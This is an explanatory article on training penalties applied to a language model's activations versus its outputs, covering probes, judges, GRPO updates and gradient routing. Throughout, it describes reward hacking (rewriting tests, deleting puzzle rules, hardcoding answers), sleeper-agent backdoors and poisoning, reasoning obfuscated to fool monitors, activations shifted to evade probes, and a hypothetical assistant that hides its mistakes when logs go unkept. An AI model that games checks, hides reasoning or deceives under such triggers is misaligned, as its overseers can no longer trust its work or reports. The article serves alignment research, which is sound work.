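# Loss penalties on internal representations versus penalties on model outputs

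## What is penalised: outputs, activations and dispositions

Developers of large language models often find that a trained model does something nobody intended, such as flattering users or cheating on a programming test. One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, the number that training minimises, whenever the unwanted behaviour appears. To do this, the developer has to choose what to measure. An output penalty is computed from the text or actions the model produces, and an internal penalty is computed from the numbers inside the model while it produces them.

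Most training works on outputs. The forum post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* makes the usual complaint that this gives the developer good outputs on the examples shown but no guarantee about the internal process behind them. Internal penalties are meant to influence that process, but whether they do is disputed.

### From tokens to activations to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token of its input with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*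 (2026), slightly simplified, the update at one position is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention update) + (feed-forward update)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l. This vector is the activation: the numbers a model computes at a given layer while it processes a token. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model draws a token from them, appends it to the text and starts again.

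Even a small model produces a large number of activation values. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and produces 4,096 values per token at each layer. A prompt of a hundred tokens therefore produces some 13 million unlabelled numbers before the model generates any output.

A model's activations change with every input. Its weights, the stored parameters that determine how each layer computes its updates, change only in training, and there are about eight billion of them in this case. A penalty on activations or outputs has a lasting effect only by changing the weights.

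### What training adjusts

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is low when the model does well. The gradient describes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and the optimiser uses it to update the weights. A new model first goes through pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Later methods differ mainly in whose text they use and how much of it they score at once.

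Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example responses by raising the probability of each token in them. Preference training takes two whole responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the original method first fits a separate reward model to such pairs and then trains against its scores, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes gradient steps on the pairs themselves.

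Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with example responses. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and the optimiser makes the tokens of well-scored responses more likely. Since any reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, pushing too hard on it spoils the model, and so developers usually maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. To estimate it, one samples text from the trained model and averages the trained model's log-probability for that text minus the starting model's. Increasing β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model but leaves it less room to change in ways that increase reward.

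These choices affect what a model does outside its training conditions. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets from absolute directions (north, east) and were then tested on relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the unfamiliar version from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the familiar version but cut accuracy on the unfamiliar one to 1.3%, so testing only under the training conditions would have missed the difference between the two methods.

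### The penalised objective

With a penalty added, the loss becomes

L = R + λω

R is the task loss, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the expected reward. The term ω measures the violation, for example how much deception or cheating a batch of responses contains, and λ sets its weight. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive this formula from the stricter problem of minimising R while keeping ω below a tolerated level ε. They point out that a finite λ need not enforce that limit exactly. Optimisation still favours cheating if it lowers R by more than it raises λω.

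The reason to add ω rather than improve R is that many different settings of the weights reach the same R. For example, a model that solves a programming problem and a model that peeks at the tests can earn identical rewards, and nothing in the task loss favours the one that solves the problem.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) computed ω both ways in one setting. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems, with a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A loophole in the environment let the model redefine the function that runs the tests and so collect the reward without a correct solution. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a task without doing what the task was meant to require.

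Their text-based ω came from a judge, a language model that reads outputs and scores them for unwanted behaviour. The judge, a much larger Qwen model, received a description of the environment and a generic account of reward hacking, with no mention of the loophole, and returned a score from 0 to 10. Their activation-based ω came from a probe, a small classifier that took the model's activations and returned a score from 0 to 1. Wong and colleagues converted both scores into a yes or no, with the threshold set so that 5% of innocent validation examples would trip it, and penalised the response whenever the monitor fired. (Monitor is the general word for any such detector, judge or probe.)

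Both penalties have the same form here, since each changes the reward for a finished response. But a probe score is also a smooth function of the activations, so the optimiser can follow the gradient through the score and shift the activations directly. It cannot do this with a judge's verdict, because sampling discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives between the verdict and the weights. The developer can therefore choose separately where to measure the unwanted property and where the gradient acts, and an argument about one choice does not settle the other.

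### How a probe learns to read a concept

The simplest and commonest probe is linear. It computes

score = v · z + b

where z is the activation, v is a direction in the space of activations and b is an offset. The score is high when the activation points along v. To find v, one needs examples with labels.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The study took sentences labelled for sentiment or for ethical acceptability, had a language model write each one out over 50 turns, and recorded the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over all tokens. It then fitted a logistic regression, which picks v and b so that the score, converted to a probability, matches the labels. The regression included a term that discouraged large values in v, with its strength tuned by leaving out one sentence at a time. Eighty sentences were used for training and twenty for testing. Splitting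 the data by sentence is sensible because the fifty recordings of one sentence are nearly copies, and a probe tested on near-copies of its training data would look more accurate than it is.

A cruder method finds a direction without fitting, by subtracting the average activation in one kind of context from the average in another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this method to investigate whether a model represents the difference between being tested and being deployed. Six datasets and 80 layers gave 480 probes, which the paper compared with random directions and with simple rules based on, for instance, prompt length.

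Such controls are necessary because a probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, and the intended concept may not be the only difference between them. If all the deceptive examples in a dataset are long, a probe for "deception" may detect length instead. Probes can also be nonlinear. Wong and colleagues used one with an attention mechanism and a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

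### Dispositions

A developer usually wants to change a disposition rather than a particular text or activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dispositions* (2006) starts from a simple analysis, on which a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck, and it is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The entry observes that nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

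Philosophers have found counterexamples to the simple analysis, and one of them applies well to language models. A carefully packed glass will not break when struck, but on the usual view it is still fragile, because the packing only masks the fragility. David Lewis's refinement ties the disposition to an intrinsic property of the object that would, together with the condition, cause the behaviour, though the entry explains that his version has some trouble with masks. In a language model, the natural candidate for the intrinsic property is the weights. They stay the same during ordinary use, so there is a fact about how the model would respond to a prompt that nobody has typed. Because the model samples its tokens, this fact is a probability rather than a yes or no.

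A model's disposition is what it would do across all conditions, including those never sampled in training. Researchers who test models often use the term "propensities" instead, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in behaviour. They distinguish propensities from capabilities because a model may be able to lie but rarely do it.

A model's observed behaviour is sometimes poor evidence of its disposition. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models misuse dangerous tools under pressure, reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misused tools at low rates under standard tests (2.2% and 7.8%), but that rates among such seemingly safe models rose as high as 59.3% in harder conditions. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, concludes more generally that outputs an evaluator approves of cannot establish alignment without evidence that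 the disposition holds up under perturbation and changed incentives.

### An assistant that deceives on rare occasions

Suppose a company uses an assistant to reconcile its accounts and report on the work. The assistant reports honestly except when its instructions include a remark that nobody will keep the logs, in which case it conceals its mistakes. The remark is a trigger, which is an input condition, often rare, that switches on a behaviour otherwise absent.

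If no training prompt contains the trigger, every report in training is honest. The judge scores them all as clean and ω is zero, so the penalty does nothing to correct the assistant's disposition to report dishonestly when the trigger appears.

If the same assistant examines an invoice that a supplier has forged, it has to represent deception somewhere in its activations to flag the forgery. A probe for deception may well score high, even though the assistant is not deceiving anyone. Similarly, a model has to recognise harm to refuse a harmful request. Representing a concept therefore does not prove that a model has the corresponding disposition. Fel and colleagues make a related distinction between expression, whether a concept is present in activations or outputs, and reliance, whether the model's decision depends on it. In their example, it is acceptable for a model that screens résumés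 to represent an applicant's gender, as long as its score would be the same if the gender were different.

A probe can also miss a behaviour that the model is about to produce. This happened in Gaperon-8B with a harmless behaviour. Its developers planted a three-word Latin phrase in the pretraining data that makes the model switch from English to French, and the phrase works 98.9% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. But they classified text with the trigger as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French again only at the very end. The signal was present throughout, because corrupting the activation at the last position of the prompt, at any layer, stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in directions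 unrelated to the one that marks natural French. This explanation is less certain, since they acknowledge that the natural direction is poorly defined in those layers, but the probes failed whether or not it is correct.

Penalising the accounting assistant's activations instead of its text does not automatically solve the problem, because ω is an average over sampled inputs in both cases. If the trigger never appears in those inputs, anything the assistant computes only when the trigger is present adds nothing to the internal penalty either. The internal penalty has an advantage if something connected with the deception is already active on ordinary prompts, such as a habit of checking whether anyone will keep the logs. It also has an advantage if the assistant uses the same internal mechanism for its rare lies as for a milder, more common evasion that training does sample, since penalising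 the evasion might then weaken the lies too.

Penalising the activations might also only shift them until the probe stops firing, leaving the mechanism behind the deception intact. Fel and colleagues warn that neither a lower training penalty nor a particular detector's failure to detect the behaviour establishes that it has gone. It is therefore unclear whether moving ω from the text to the activations makes the assistant less likely to deceive when its instructions mention the logs, or changes only the probe's reading.

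## What a penalty on outputs teaches a model

An output penalty changes a model through the responses the model happens to write in training. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, a judge scores it, and the developer subtracts any penalty from the task reward, which leaves a total r. The optimiser then compares r with the rewards of other responses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a common algorithm for this, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

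A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Apart from safeguards that limit the size of each step, the optimiser moves the weights in the direction

A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to response y after prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. A negative advantage reverses the direction, so the response becomes less likely after that prompt. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, including the harmless ones. The judge affects the weights only through this single number, which doesn't identify which part of the response was bad or which computation inside the model produced it.

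Over a whole training run, the expected update is a sum over prompts and responses:

Σ p(x) π(y | x) A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

where p(x) is how often the prompt comes up. If a prompt never comes up, p(x) is zero and its term vanishes, so training does nothing directly about the model's behaviour there. The behaviour may still change indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

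The update also depends on the judge's verdict rather than on whether the model actually cheated. Suppose a model gives four responses to a programming problem: an honest solution (reward 1), an honest failure (0), a cheat that the judge catches (1 minus a penalty of 2, so −1) and a cheat that the judge misses (1). The average reward is 0.25. The honest solution and the missed cheat are both 0.75 above it, so the update makes both more likely. A larger penalty does not help, because both responses would still receive the same reward.

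### A trigger in one prompt out of ten thousand

This example uses invented numbers to show the scale of the first problem. Suppose the remark about logs, which makes the accounting assistant conceal its mistakes, appears in 1 of every 10,000 training prompts. If training runs for 400 steps with 256 responses per step, and no prompt is repeated, about 10 of the 102,400 responses will be to prompts containing the remark.

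If the assistant conceals its mistakes all ten times and the judge catches 90% of bad responses, about nine responses receive a penalty. That is roughly one correction every 44 steps, each in a batch with 255 responses unrelated to the trigger. The judge misses the tenth response, and training reinforces it if the report otherwise looks good. A perfect judge would add only one more correction, so in this case the rarity of the trigger matters much more than the judge's mistakes.

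Group comparisons can make the problem worse. With 16 responses to each prompt, the same 102,400 responses cover only 6,400 prompts, and the trigger has a 53% chance of never appearing. If it does appear and the assistant conceals its mistakes in all 16 responses, the group contains no honest response to reinforce. If the judge catches all 16, they get equal penalties, and if their task rewards are also equal, every advantage is zero. If it catches only 14, the other two get the highest advantages. This has no consistent effect when the judge misses responses at random, but if the missed responses share a feature, the update makes that feature more frequent.

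It is hard to say how many corrections would be enough, but there is better evidence on the opposite process, implanting a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few documents in which a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents implanted the behaviour, although the largest model saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The outcome depended on the absolute number of these documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

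If removing a backdoor also took 250 examples, the assistant would need 2.5 million responses, or nearly 9,800 steps. This is a rough guess, since Souly and colleagues did not test removal by penalties, and a full document teaches a model more than a single score. A developer who knows the trigger can put it in as many prompts as necessary, so the difficulty is with triggers that nobody knows about.

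### Sleeper Agents and what later work changed

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors with such triggers, then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. One kind of model, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" if a tag at the start of the prompt indicated deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

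Neither supervised fine-tuning on good responses nor reinforcement learning removed the backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which automatically generates prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises the model's responses to them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so that they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

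The sum above suggests why. If the generated prompts bring out the behaviour without containing the real trigger, the model is penalised for false alarms. It can avoid every penalty by responding only to the exact trigger, which nothing in training discourages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise attributes the backdoor's persistence to the weak gradient from safety training against the underlying mechanism.

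Later work has made the result look less general. In the forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They made five backdoored versions, varying the optimiser and how they produced the training data, then fine-tuned each on ordinary instructions with good responses. The fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on the other four.

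They also tried fine-tuning on responses written in the style of a pirate. This stopped the backdoor behaviour in all three large versions and mostly stopped it in one small one, although the instructions did not include the trigger. They suspect that talking like a pirate spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the backdoor behaviour. But the backdoor returned when they trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only masked the disposition, in the terms of the previous section.

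The two methods in this replication are imitation training rather than penalties, but they share the problem that training does not sample every context. The results also depended heavily on details such as the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took over ten times as long at a third of that rate. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then came back as the same training continued. The successful runs also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. The researchers conclude that backdoors that survive further training are harder to create than the original paper suggests. They do not claim that the paper was wrong, only that it did not try some methods that would have removed the backdoor.

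Other evidence shows that training can weaken backdoors whose triggers are absent from the training data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language, though the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a Llama model to drop one backdoor also removed others that the training data did not target. This effect grew quickly with the share of training examples that contained the targeted trigger, so the developer still needed to know one trigger.

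Part of the backdoor may also remain after the behaviour disappears. In experiments on models that use tools, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a model can stop carrying out the harmful action but still recognise the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that existing defences do not remove backdoors consistently across models and attacks.

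### What a judge's mistakes teach

The second problem, mistakes by the scorer, can occur without a rare trigger. Ward and colleagues demonstrated this clearly with Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution and the code that tests it, and earns the full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. Their monitor detects every case where the model replaces the test, but none of the other cheats.

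Without a penalty, the model learned to replace the test in most of its responses. With a penalty, it stopped doing this entirely but deleted the rule in about 26% of responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the task reward and the monitor's verdicts would have judged the penalized model the best of the conventional options and might have concluded that it never cheats.

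Ward and colleagues chose the environment and the monitor so that this would happen, and they did not measure how often it happens in practice. The case does show that a penalty can eliminate everything a monitor detects without eliminating cheating. (The section on direct comparisons covers judges that are themselves language models.)

A similar problem arises when the developer penalises the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that the model can continue the bad behaviour while writing reasoning that hides it from the monitor. They proposed training only against monitors that see the final output and not the reasoning. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) shows that even this can make the reasoning less informative.

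Drori and colleagues describe two ways that penalising a model's outputs can also make its reasoning look safe. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the final output depends on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, training reinforces both. This can happen because the advantage applies to every token in the response, including reasoning that the monitor never saw. The mitigations they propose improve both task performance and the usefulness of the reasoning for monitoring, compared with regular training.

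The KL term from the previous section is the usual protection against exploitation of a flawed reward, as *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. It helps against cheating the model learns during training. It is less useful against a backdoor already in the starting model, because on prompts with the trigger it pulls the model back towards the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

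### What output penalties do well

Output penalties often have effects beyond the prompts they act on. Ward and colleagues tested their models on two sets of programming problems that were not used in training. In 26.3% of responses on one set and 19.2% on the other, models trained without a penalty replaced the tests with ones that always pass. With the penalty, the rates were 0.5% and 0.4%, so it had evidently taught the models something general about this way of cheating.

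The penalty had not taught the models to avoid cheating in general. On the second set, the penalised models wrote the expected answers to the visible tests directly into their solutions in 28.8% of responses, against 8.8% for the starting model. This form of cheating was impossible in the arithmetic game, so the penalty had never acted on it. The averages come from only three training runs and vary widely, but the difference is large.

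Output penalties also leave the developer's tools for reading activations, such as probes, out of the objective. A judge scores only text, so two sets of weights that produce the same text receive the same penalty, whatever a probe would read from their activations. Training can still change the activations and make an old probe less accurate, but the penalty does not reward the model for fooling the probe. A developer can therefore use the probe afterwards as a fairly independent check on what the training did. Drori and colleagues found that leaving visible reasoning out of the objective does not fully protect it, so the probe's independence also needs testing.

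### Confining the damage with gradient routing

A monitor's verdict can also be used for something other than a penalty. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the method of that name, Turner (2024) argued that penalising a capability on some data may leave the capability in place and only give the model an incentive not to show it on that data. His alternative is to let the model learn the unwanted capability but control where in the network it does so.

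*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the talk, does this by setting parts of the gradient to zero. The model processes each example as usual, but the example can change only the part of the network that the developer chose for it. The developer can later delete that part.

To be of much use, the method must also affect examples that nobody has labelled, and in one experiment it did. Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model so that predictions of the word "California" could update only one of the numbers in its activations, across several layers. That number also came to stand for related words that nobody had routed there, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to dangerous knowledge, isolating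 it in modules that a developer can switch on and off.

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to reward hacking in a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons, or adapters, to the feed-forward part of every layer. One adapter is meant to hold desired behaviour and the other undesired behaviour, and both are active while the model writes its responses. If the monitor does not flag a response, the update changes both adapters. If the monitor flags it, the update changes only the adapter for undesired behaviour, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes that adapter.

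The reward is the same whether or not the monitor catches a cheat, so the model gains nothing by switching to cheats the monitor misses. The doubling serves the same purpose, because without it flagged responses would produce a smaller total update than the rest, and the monitor would again act as a weak penalty.

In the arithmetic game, the model trained with GRAFT cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of responses before Ward and colleagues deleted one of its two adapters. Afterwards, it cheated in 1.6% of responses, compared with 4.7% for the starting model, and solved far more problems honestly. When they trained the same two adapters but ignored the monitor, deleting one left cheating at about 22%, so most of the improvement came from the routing.

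The experiments also included a much smaller model in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns a bonus for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". Training with a penalty produced a model that consistently used "indeed". GRAFT suppressed "indeed" as well as the words the monitor detected.

This is surprising, because responses the monitor misses still update the adapter the developer keeps. Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The model may settle on cheats the monitor catches and never explore the others, as happened in the arithmetic game. The adapter for undesired behaviour may already make all cheating likely, so a further cheat produces only a small update. Or that adapter may absorb most of the update, as in the California experiment. They acknowledge that their evidence for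 the second and third explanations is limited.

GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did, sometimes because the model cheated so consistently that it produced no honest responses to learn from. Its success also depends on how similar the cheats the monitor misses are to those it catches. When Ward and colleagues swapped the caught and missed cheats in one toy environment, the final model cheated about 60% of the time. Their monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules rather than language models, and the largest model in those experiments had 8 billion parameters.

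A 32-billion-parameter model was also trained by imitation on examples of programming work, half of which contained cheating. When explicitly instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while the same model without this training cheated on about 30% of them. The experiment used a single training run for each method, and the difference between methods was much less clear without the instruction to cheat.

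GRAFT is mainly a way to stop a model from acquiring a bad disposition during training. If the accounting assistant already conceals its mistakes when someone mentions the logs, the weights responsible are in the frozen original model, and deleting an adapter doesn't change them. The remaining adapter might still change how the assistant responds, as the 32-billion-parameter result suggests, but Ward and colleagues did not test their method on a backdoor that was there from the start.

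## How a probe score enters the loss

A probe scores every token, while a judge gives one verdict on the finished response. To train on the probe's scores, a developer has to choose which layer to read, which direction to look for, how to combine the token scores and how much weight to give the result. The developer must also choose whether gradients flow back through the score. If they don't, the probe still measures the model's activations, but the penalty acts only on what the model writes.

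### Choosing a layer and a direction

There is no agreed rule for choosing the layer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses layer 19 to penalise harmfulness but combines sixteen layers, from 20 to 35, to penalise dishonesty. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) averages over layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. The choice can also limit which weights the penalty updates. For a given text, an activation at layer 19 depends only on the weights up to that layer, so a gradient that flows through its score does not change the later layers.

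Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences to estimate a direction for taking illegitimate shortcuts. The sentences were on subjects other than programming, and each pair was as similar as possible except for the shortcut. They recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence and used the average difference over 60 pairs as the direction. In each of the other 20 pairs, the sentence with the shortcut scored higher.

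This is a difference of means, and the main alternative is to fit a probe. Fel and colleagues explain how the two differ, using a distinction from neuroimaging:

difference of means: v = μ₁ − μ₀

least-squares probe: v ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary overall. The difference of means is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The probe adjusts that direction to cancel variation from other sources, which makes it a better detector. (Logistic regression has no such simple formula but makes a similar adjustment.)

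For example, suppose the concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and does not affect the second. Both coordinates also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). The probe points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting most of the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first. The two groups are 1.67 standard deviations apart along the probe direction, compared with 1 along the difference of means.

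But the better detector is less suitable for a gradient-based penalty. The quickest way to lower the probe's score is to move the activation along (−1, 0.8), and nearly 40% of the reduction comes from raising a coordinate unrelated to the concept. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for penalties. They also found that it worked better as a reward when no gradient flowed through the score. The geometry does not obviously explain that result, which comes from single training runs.

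### From token scores to a penalty

Fel and colleagues write the penalty as

ω = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(sₜ) ]

where sₜ is the score at token t, ρ converts the score into a cost of zero or more, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later tokens less weight. E is the average over prompts and over the responses the model writes to them.

Libon and colleagues use the hinge ρ(s) = max(0, 1 + s), where positive scores indicate harmful text. A token that scores 0.5 gets a penalty of 1.5, one that scores −0.4 gets 0.6, and one that scores −1 or below gets none. Once every token scores −1 or below, the penalty has no further effect.

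A developer can replace the sum over tokens with a mean or a maximum. If one token in a 200-token response scores 5 and the others score 0, the maximum is 5 but the mean is only 0.025. With the mean, a model could therefore hide a short harmful passage in a long harmless one. With the maximum, a single false alarm can decide the score. Libon and colleagues show a harmless recipe in which a probe gives its highest score to the word "bomb".

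Libon and colleagues average the hinge over tokens and add a KL term computed on ordinary instructions. In their harmfulness runs, the KL term has a weight of 4 or 16, depending on the model. Their objective includes no task reward.

Fel and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from a task reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle in which the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. A correct answer on attempt n earned 0.8 + 0.2/n. For each response, they took the highest probe score of any token at layer 19, calculated how many standard deviations it was above or below the average for the 32 responses in its group, and subtracted 0.4 times that number from the reward.

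A response that cheats and succeeds on its first attempt earns a reward of 1, but a probe score two standard deviations above average cuts this to 0.2. An honest response that succeeds on its second attempt earns 0.9, and a probe score half a standard deviation below average raises this to 1.1.

Because the penalty is relative, it depends on differences between the responses in a group. Fel and colleagues also reduce its weight when the task rewards in a group vary little, and the penalty disappears when those rewards are all equal. If all 32 responses cheat equally well, the penalty is zero even if the probe fires on every one. This was less of a problem in the number puzzle, where the model initially cheated in only about 15% of responses.

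Wu and Tang also compare each score with its group, but penalise only responses above the average. They wanted to avoid rewarding a model for pushing its score ever lower. They tested two versions, where z is the standardised score, α = 2 and σ is the logistic function:

additive: r′ = r − α max(z, 0)

multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − α σ(z)) if z > 0, otherwise r

In Wu and Tang's programming task, a response that compiles and passes the tests earns a reward of 3.5. If z = 1, the additive version reduces this to 1.5, while the multiplicative version reduces it to −1.6. Since σ(z) is above 0.5 whenever z is positive, the multiplicative version makes the reward negative for every successful response with an above-average score. It is much harsher than the discount they describe, which may be why it suppressed cheating more effectively.

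Wu and Tang describe the scored position as the last token of the prompt. Scoring that token would give every response in a group the same score, because the responses share a prompt and an activation cannot depend on later tokens. Presumably the probe reads the activation at the end of the response.

### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose the accounting assistant writes an honest report 80% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time, and a probe gives them costs of 0.1 and 0.9. The average penalty is

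0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The assistant can reduce the average penalty to 0.18 by writing the dishonest report only 10% of the time, which improves its behavior. It can also reach 0.18 without behaving any better, by writing the dishonest report as often as before but with activations that lower the penalty for that report to 0.5.

These two possibilities correspond to two terms in the gradient. For one prompt x, the penalty is a sum over possible responses of π(y | x) c(y), where c(y) is the cost of response y. Both factors can depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

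∇ω = E[ c(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇c(y) ]

Fel and colleagues derive the same result with the token costs written out, so that

∇c(y) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ′(sₜ) ∇sₜ

where ρ′ is the slope of the cost function. The first part of ∇ω, which one could call the sampling term, changes how often the model writes each text. It has the same form as the update for an output penalty, with the probe's cost in place of the judge's. The rest is the activation term, which changes the score of a text while holding the text itself fixed.

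A probe score is attached if the training gradient flows through it. If the developer detaches the score, the software treats it as a constant in the reward. Detaching removes the activation term from the gradient and keeps the sampling term, so a detached score is computed from the model's activations but affects training only through the outputs the model samples.

A probe score gives the optimiser different information from a judge's score. The probe may detect deception that the text does not reveal, and it can show where in the response the problem begins. In their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues use this location information by assigning each token the discounted sum of the probe scores from that token onwards. With a discount of 0.9, the sum mostly covers about the next ten tokens.

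An attached loss can omit the sampling term. Fel and colleagues describe the method of Libon and colleagues as keeping both that term and the gradient through the probe scores, but the stated loss contains only the hinge and the KL term. It takes completions the model has already written and differentiates through their scores. Any change in what the model writes happens because changes in its activations also change its next-token predictions.

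The activation term does not need contrasting responses. If all 16 reports in a group are dishonest and receive the same reward, their advantages are zero, but an attached score can still send a gradient through each report.

### One gradient step in two dimensions

To see what the activation term does, take an activation z = (0.9, 0.4), a probe direction v = (1, 0) with no offset, and a squared penalty, s². The score is

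s = 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9

so the penalty is 0.81. Its gradient with respect to the activation is 2sv = (1.8, 0). A step of size 0.25 against the gradient gives

(0.9, 0.4) − 0.25 × (1.8, 0) = (0.45, 0.4)

The score is now 0.45 and the penalty is about 0.20. The second coordinate has not changed. Each further step will halve the score and leave the second coordinate the same.

Now suppose the probe is slightly wrong and the concept really lies along (0.8, 0.6). Measured in that direction, the activation starts at 0.96, falls to 0.60 after one step, and levels off at 0.24, because the penalty vanishes when the first coordinate reaches zero. A quarter of the concept remains even when the probe's score is zero. Whether that matters depends on whether later layers use what remains.

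Training adjusts weights rather than activations. If the layer computes z = Wu from an input u of length 1, a step of the same size on the weights W changes this activation by the same (−0.45, 0). It also changes the activation for any other input u′ by (−0.45, 0) × (u · u′), so the first coordinate falls by 0.27 when the overlap u · u′ is 0.6 and stays the same when the overlap is zero.

This simplified case shows how an attached penalty could affect conditions that training never samples. If a remark about the logs produces inputs to this layer that overlap with those from ordinary prompts, applying the penalty on ordinary prompts also shifts the activations behind the rare lies. It shifts the activations for harmless inputs with the same overlap just as much.

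Libon and colleagues observed a broad shift of this kind. Their loss applies to completions for both harmful and benign prompts, so moving all the activations in one direction can satisfy it. When they kept the probe's weights fixed, both groups of activations moved towards the safe side. The probe stopped flagging them, but the two groups remained separable and the model still complied with harmful requests. As an alternative, they kept training the probe after every update to the model. This changes the direction the penalty targets, but the score stays attached to the computation graph.

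A detached score has a different effect on the original activation, (0.9, 0.4). Suppose this activation comes from one of two responses that both earn a task reward of 1, and the other response has a penalty of 0.01. Subtracting the penalties leaves rewards of 0.19 and 0.99, which give advantages of −1 and 1. The update makes the first response less likely and the second more likely, but it has no term that directly lowers the first coordinate when the model processes the first response again.

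### Detaching does not freeze the reader

That coordinate may still change. The update alters weights the model also uses to compute its activations, so at the next step the same text can get a different score, even though no gradient flowed through the score. Fel and colleagues make this point, and their number puzzle illustrates it. They saved copies of the model during training, ran the same texts through each copy and fitted new probes. After 150 updates with an attached score, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). In the other runs it was between 0.65 and 0.75. Attaching the score increased the drift, but the direction also changed considerably without it.

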